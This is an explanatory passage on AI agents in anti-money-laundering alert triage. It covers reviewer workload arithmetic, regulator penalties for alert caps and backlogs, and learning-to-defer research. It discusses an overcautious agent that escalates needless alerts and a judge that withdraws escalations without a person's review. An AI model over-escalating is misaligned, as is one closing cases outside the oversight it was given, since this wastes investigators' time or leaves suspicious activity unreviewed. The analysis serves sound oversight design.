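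Many people who make this objection sell the alternative. Baran Ozkan, chief executive of the compliance software vendor Flagright, says in PYMNTS's *AI Moves Compliance From Detection to Investigation* (2026) that the bottleneck has already shifted from detecting suspicious activity to investigating it. He estimates that resolving one false positive costs $10 to $30. McKinsey, which advises banks on automating this work, recommends leaving people only the hardest exceptions and escalations, typically less than 15 to 20 percent of the total, and checking the agents' work by sample. It estimates that one person can supervise 20 or more agents.

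According to RegTech Analyst's *FinCEN's AI signal is reshaping AML compliance now*, the vendor AiPrise argues that manual review is no longer the cautious choice, because FinCEN's proposed rule would judge programmes by their results. But AiPrise's examples are of analysts collecting company records and documents by hand, and an agent can do that work without being allowed to make any decisions.

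Malka Sprung, founder of the start-up GOLDAi, raised the same concern in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* argues that live human review of agents does not scale, and that people do better at designing rules and handling the cases those rules refer to them. Sprung discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which does not come from a vendor, also treats agents that outpace human review as a main cause of failing oversight.

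### One month of 10,000 alerts

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much of the objection is true. A bank receives 10,000 alerts a month, an analyst takes 30 minutes to work each one by hand, and investigators spend three hours on each of the 500 that analysts escalate. That makes 5,000 hours a month for first-level analysts and 1,500 for second-level investigators.

If an agent prepares each alert and recommends an outcome, an analyst can approve the recommendation in 12 minutes. If the bank also lets the agent close 6,000 easy alerts alone, analysts approve its recommendations on the other 4,000 and spend 30 minutes reviewing each alert in a 5 percent sample of the closures. The last column shows the same month with an agent that escalates 1,200 alerts instead of 500.

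| Design | First-level hours | Total with 500 escalations | Total with 1,200 escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts do everything by hand | 5,000 | 6,500 | |
| Agent recommends, a person approves each alert | 2,000 | 3,500 | 5,600 |
| Agent closes 6,000 alone, a person approves the rest | 950 | 2,450 | 4,550 |

With 500 escalations, the escalation-only design cuts the full-time staff needed from about 39 to 21, and auto-close would cut it to 15. A faster agent would not reduce the remaining 3,500 staff hours, so the objection is right that human time sets the limit.

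But auto-close has a similar limit. Even if the agent closed every harmless alert correctly and nobody sampled its work, the 500 investigations would still take 1,500 hours, a little under a quarter of the original total. McKinsey's highest estimate, a productivity gain of 2,000 percent, would mean finishing the month's work in about 310 hours, enough for roughly 100 investigations and nothing else. A bank could reach that gain only by letting agents conclude most second-level cases, which is a much bigger step than letting them close easy alerts.

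The 700 extra escalations in the last column take 2,100 hours, twice the 1,050 that auto-close saves, so they matter more than the choice between the two designs. One needless escalation uses up the time saved by auto-closing about 17 alerts. A bank whose agent escalates too much is therefore better off fixing that than giving the agent more authority.

The calculation assumes that every escalation the agent proposes reaches an investigator. If analysts rejected the 700 needless ones on review, the total would return to 3,500 hours. This is a reason to have a person approve escalations, even though escalating looks like the safe action to leave to an agent. Larkfield lets its agent escalate up to 60 alerts a day on its own. Over 21 working days that is 1,260, so the agent would never have reached the limit this month. A better trigger would be the share of the agent's escalations that investigators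 close without finding anything.

Analysts may not turn back many of the agent's escalations, because they can be blamed for closing a real alert but rarely are for escalating a harmless one. For the same reason, the project team will tell the agent to be more careful after a missed case, and nobody has as strong a reason to tell it to be less careful.

If cases reach second-level investigators faster than they can finish them, the backlog keeps growing. Ten investigators can finish about 550 three-hour cases a month. If 1,200 arrive each month, about 650 are left over, and after three months the backlog is about 1,950 cases, or three and a half months of work for the team.

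### What regulators have done about full queues

U.S. Bank kept its queue short by limiting the number of alerts that entered it. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from at least 2009 until July 2014 the bank set its monitoring software to generate a certain number of alerts each month. It also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. The caps let it employ fewer people. In 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators, and an employee's notes described the number of alerts it worked as "based solely on staffing levels".

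The bank knew the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity. Its staff used to sample the alerts just beyond the caps, and in November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, an average of half the sampled transactions had led to a SAR. Managers stopped the sampling in April 2012 and kept the caps. The bank later reviewed part of the period and filed more than 2,000 late SARs on transactions worth over $700 million.

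FinCEN fined the bank $185 million, saying it had chosen to cap alerts instead of adding capacity. It separately fined a former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000, partly over the caps. The bank's compliance staff had warned managers for years. In a 2009 memo, the head of its anti-money-laundering programme called the team "stretched dangerously thin" and projected 47 percent more alerts.

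Coinbase and Block let alerts pile up. Axios' *Coinbase reaches $100 million settlement with New York regulators over compliance shortcomings* (2023) reports that New York's financial regulator found more than 100,000 unreviewed monitoring alerts at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late 2021. Coinbase customers' transaction activity in November 2021 was 25 times what it was in January 2020. Payments Dive reports that some potentially suspicious activity went uninvestigated for months. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

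Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, settled with the same regulator for $40 million, according to Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025). Its backlog grew from 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. BankersOnline attributes this partly to Block's failure to predict how customer growth would affect alert volumes. The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that Block filed some SARs more than a year after the alert.

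These queues filled because the businesses grew or the bank would not hire, not because of an AI agent. But the cases show that when nobody can clear a queue, whatever filled it, reports arrive too late to help the police and customers who should have been investigated carry on as before.

Supporters and opponents of auto-close can both cite U.S. Bank. Supporters can point out that the bank got into trouble because it had too few people for its alerts, and opponents can answer that its limits on alerts left some unread, as auto-close does. Limits and auto-close differ in how the bank chooses which alerts go unread. U.S. Bank based its limits on headcount and kept them after its own tests showed that many of the unread alerts were suspicious. An alert type qualifies for auto-close when samples show that almost all of its alerts are harmless. A bank that let an agent close whatever alerts its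 analysts had no time to read would be repeating U.S. Bank's mistake.

The same test applies to Larkfield's daily limit on escalations. The system leaves alerts above the limit to analysts. If it discarded them, the limit would be an alert cap.

### How researchers model scarce reviewers

The earlier cost rule determines when an agent should hand over a case, but it sets the same cost for every review. Researchers have since studied what changes when reviewers are few and busy. Most of this work belongs to a field called learning to defer, in which software estimates whether it or a person is more likely to be right about a case, and passes the case on if the person is.

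Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software, applied the idea to fraud review. *FiFAR* (2023) supplied a fraud dataset with simulated analysts of varying skill and a limit on how many cases each could take. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) then introduced a system to share out the alerts. One model estimates the chance that a bank account application is fraudulent. Another learns from past decisions which analyst is likely to get which kind of case right. A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's limit.

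Assigning the whole batch of cases together matters because a system that considered them one at a time would send them all to the best analyst. The researchers also note that a workload balanced over a month may not be balanced each day, since people have days off.

In tests with nine simulated analysts, the system cut the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods. That is a useful gain for a change that gives software no new authority, although real analysts may be harder to predict. The software and each analyst received roughly a tenth of the cases, so the result shows the value of matching cases to people but not how many cases the software should keep.

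In that system a case never waits, because each batch is small enough for the people available. Research on moderating social media posts introduced queues. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise platforms for using fixed thresholds to choose posts for human review, because a threshold that suits a quiet day sends reviewers too many posts on a busy one. Their rule sends a post to a person only if the expected harm from relying on the software exceeds the delay that adding the post would cause for the others. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

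*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) applies this to language models. In its setup, a model answers each question and gives a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to experts. Accepting a wrong answer and having an expert review a question both cost money, and each question in the queue costs a little more for every period it waits.

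They prove that the best policy compares two amounts. One is the expected cost of accepting the model's answer, and the other is the cost of a review plus all the future delay that it adds. The bar for sending a question to an expert therefore depends on the backlog. With *p* as the chance that an alert is suspicious, *M* as the cost of a missed case and *c* as the cost of a review, the earlier rule let an agent close an alert if *p* was below *c* / *M*. Adding a delay cost *d* turns this into

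*p* < (*c* + *d*) / *M*.

With the earlier figures of $25 per review and $50,000 per missed case, the limit is 1 in 2,000 when no other cases are waiting. If adding a case delays others at a cost of $75, the limit rises to 1 in 500.

Doubling a backlog can roughly quadruple the total time cases spend waiting. If a single reviewer has a fixed chance of finishing a case in each period, the expected total wait while *b* cases clear is proportional to *b*(*b* + 1)/2, which is 5,050 units for a backlog of 100 and 20,100 for a backlog of 200.

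Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics and medical questions, using versions of the open model Qwen. Taking the queue into account was essential when new questions arrived before experts had finished the previous ones, but made no difference otherwise. The researchers assume that experts are always right, but bank analysts make mistakes.

If a bank applied this policy directly, its agent would close riskier alerts as the queue grew, and US examiners check that banks do not fit their monitoring to their staffing. The mathematics treats the number of reviewers as fixed, whereas FinCEN treated it as something U.S. Bank had chosen. A bank can use the delay cost to decide how many investigators to hire. When analysts have time to spare, it can also send them some of the alerts the agent would have closed, but it should not raise the agent's limit for closing alerts alone because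 the backlog has grown.

In the Saketos paper, the system learns whether the model was right only when it sends a question to an expert. An ordinary running estimate of the model's accuracy at a given confidence level can become too optimistic early on. The system then accepts answers at that level and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. The paper's method avoids this by assuming the worst about each confidence level until experts have reviewed enough answers. The equivalent for a bank is to have people review all alerts of a new type at first, before the agent closes any.

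### Saving hours without new authority

Defenders of the escalation-only design have several ways to shorten the queue. The most obvious is to prepare the evidence better, which already accounts for the drop from 30 minutes to 12 in the example. Analysts who used the system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* said its written explanations made triage less mentally demanding and pointed them to warning signs they did not usually monitor. These comments don't show whether triage took less time.

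Preparation saves the most time at second level, where staff spend most of their hours. If an agent halved the three-hour investigation time, as FNBO says its agents did for sanctions alerts and due diligence, the bank would save 750 hours in the month with 500 escalations and 1,800 in the month with 1,200. Auto-close saves 1,050 in both. So a bank with overloaded investigators gains more by letting an agent assemble their files, and auto-close saves more only when there are few escalations.

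Faster approvals also reduce the time auto-close would save. If an analyst needed six minutes instead of 12, letting the agent close 6,000 alerts would free 450 hours instead of 1,050. But there is a limit to how much approvals can be sped up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how hurried approval can become a formality when people who answer one request after another stop reading them closely.

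#### Putting the worst cases first

Ranking the queue changes which cases wait, though it doesn't reduce the work. If 1,200 cases are waiting, 60 of them deserve a report, and the investigators can finish 500 this month, they would reach about 25 of the 60 in random order. A ranking that put 54 of the 60 in the first 500 would more than double that, with the same staff and no new authority for the agent.

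The weak point is the other six cases, which may never reach an investigator if new cases keep arriving and rank above them. The bank would then have effectively closed them. A rule that moves any case to the front after, say, 30 days prevents this. It also lets investigators regularly check cases that were ranked as low risk.

#### Raising fewer poor alerts

A bank can also stop harmless alerts before they reach anyone, as the new money mule system described earlier did. This saves the most time on rules that feed the second-level queue. In the example, a rule whose 700 monthly alerts all end up with investigators, who find nothing, takes up 2,240 staff hours a month, more than twice what auto-close saves.

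Sprung points to a case study in the Financial Stability Board's consultation report, in which an agent proposes new fraud detection rules and the bank's analysts approve each one before it takes effect. This uses human time well, since a person who spends two days on one rule affects thousands of later alerts. But each rule they approve determines which activity nobody will review, so it deserves the same testing as an alert type that is closed automatically.

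*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) shows how much laundering can be missed when the only aim of reducing alerts is to cut workload. Its machine learning system cut investigators' work to roughly a thousandth of what a conventional set of rules would create, assuming 20 minutes per alert. At that setting it caught only about 3.8 percent of the laundering, which a bank that advertised only the hours saved would not reveal. The paper acknowledges the low detection rate and relies on tips, information from other institutions and audits to find the rest.

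The same risk applies to the measures vendors recommend. Allen advises compliance teams to report how long each alert takes, how many alerts they clear, and the agent's precision and recall. He defines precision as a check that nothing was closed that should have escalated, and recall as the share of harmless alerts the agent clears. By those definitions, an agent that closed every alert at the community bank without reading it would have near-perfect precision and perfect recall. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* uses a better method. It fixes the share of suspicious alerts the system must catch, then counts how many alerts people still have to handle.

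#### A checker for escalations

Computer security teams have a similar problem with alerts about possible attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a system on 1,247 security alerts. One part of the system commits to a view on each alert, and a second part, the judge, makes the final decision. The judge overturned 31 of these views, and in all 31 cases it correctly stopped the system from escalating a harmless alert.

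An over-cautious agent needs that kind of correction. But with no mistakes in 31 reversals, the true error rate could still be as high as 9 percent. A judge that withdraws an escalation before any person sees it is also closing an alert, so in an escalation-only design it should send an analyst a recommendation instead. The analyst's twelve-minute review then replaces three hours of an investigator's work.

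### Where the bottleneck should be

If human judgement is the part of the process that protects people, cases should wait for it, even if that creates a bottleneck. A queue of cases that need judgement also shows that the bank needs more investigators. If an agent decides those cases instead, the bank loses that signal.

This argument is good for second-level review, where an analyst has already found something odd, but poor for first-level approval. In the example, analysts spend 2,000 of the 3,500 hours approving alerts, 95 percent of which go no further. Many of those, like the one for Marcus Bell's monthly salary, involve hardly any judgement. Auto-close raises the share of human time spent on investigations from 43 to 61 percent.

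According to Sprung's paper, a person's decision counts as a real control only if that person has the authority, relevant evidence and time to make it, and leaves a record that others can check. A bank with 10,000 approvals a month and too few analysts can't meet this condition on time, so it has a bottleneck without the protection that would justify it. It should either hire more analysts or reduce the number of alerts that need a person's approval.

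### Between approving everything and approving nothing

Outside banking, AI companies have started to offer oversight that lets people do more than approve or reject an agent's action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists designs in which people review an agent's plan before it starts, change a proposed action, or redirect the agent midway, and in which the agent flags uncertainty and irreversible steps. Amazon's service for building agents, for instance, offers both a simple confirmation and a handover in which a person can change the details. These designs suit investigations, where five minutes spent correcting the agent's plan could save an hour of useless searches, but they are too slow for thousands of easy alerts.

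For those alerts, a bank could use batch approval, approval by sample or closure after a waiting period. The table shows each method applied to the 6,000 easiest alerts in the example. Analysts still review the other 4,000 one by one, and there are 500 escalations in total. The hours are illustrative.

| Treatment of the 6,000 | Total hours in the month | What a person reads before closure | Chance that a person opens one particular bad alert before it closes |
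|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each one | 3,500 | Every alert | Certain, though the analyst may miss the problem |
| Batch approval | 2,400 | A summary line for every alert, and 3 files in 20 | 15 percent |
| Approval by sample | 2,600 | 1 file in 10 | 10 percent |
| Closure after a waiting period, with 5 percent sampled later | 2,510 | Nothing, unless something new happens | Depends on whether a new sign appears in time |
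| Auto-close, with 5 percent sampled later | 2,450 | Nothing | None |

In batch approval, the agent groups alerts that share an explanation, and an analyst approves 20 at once after reading a table of them and opening three. At 20 minutes a batch, this takes 100 hours. That is slightly less than auto-close takes because no one reviews a sample afterward, so the saving partly reflects less checking. The main advantage of batch approval is that an analyst reading the table might spot a shared phone number, like the one in the earlier example of 40 customers.

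The drawback of deciding alerts in batches is that the bank's records will show an analyst deciding 20 alerts even if they read only three, so the log should also show which files they opened. Software rather than the agent should form the batches, using facts the bank has checked, because an agent that misunderstands an alert is likely to put it in a batch where it looks normal.

Approval by sample holds back a day's proposed closures while an analyst reads a tenth of them. If the analyst finds a mistake, people read the whole day's batch. The example produces about 286 such closures per working day, so the sample is 29. If two of the 286 are wrong, the sample has only a 19 percent chance of including at least one of them. If an update breaks the agent and it starts getting one in ten wrong, the chance of catching the fault that day is about 95 percent. So this design protects well against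 a sudden fault but poorly against the rare missed case. Auto-close with a later sample would reveal the same fault, but only after the alerts had closed.

With a waiting period, an alert stays open for, say, ten days after the agent proposes to close it. It then closes automatically unless an analyst objects or new information arrives, such as another alert, a police request or a complaint from a fraud victim. In the example, new information on 120 of the 6,000 alerts adds 60 hours of reading. The wait gives the bank more facts without using more staff, but nobody has to look at an alert if nothing happens. The wait also does little for victims if the money left on the first day.

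U.S. Bank had a rule with a similar waiting period, but it blocked new alerts instead of acting on them. For 90 days after an alert on an account, certain monitoring rules could not raise another, however suspicious the new activity looked and whether or not the earlier alert had led to a SAR. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. In a sound design, a new alert during the waiting period stops the closure and sends both alerts to a person, much like the 90-day follow-up in the OCC's 2019 letter.

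A ten-day wait also means about 2,000 alerts are open at any time, which looks like a backlog in a monthly report. The bank needs to count them separately from alerts that nobody has worked on, or a real backlog could grow unnoticed.
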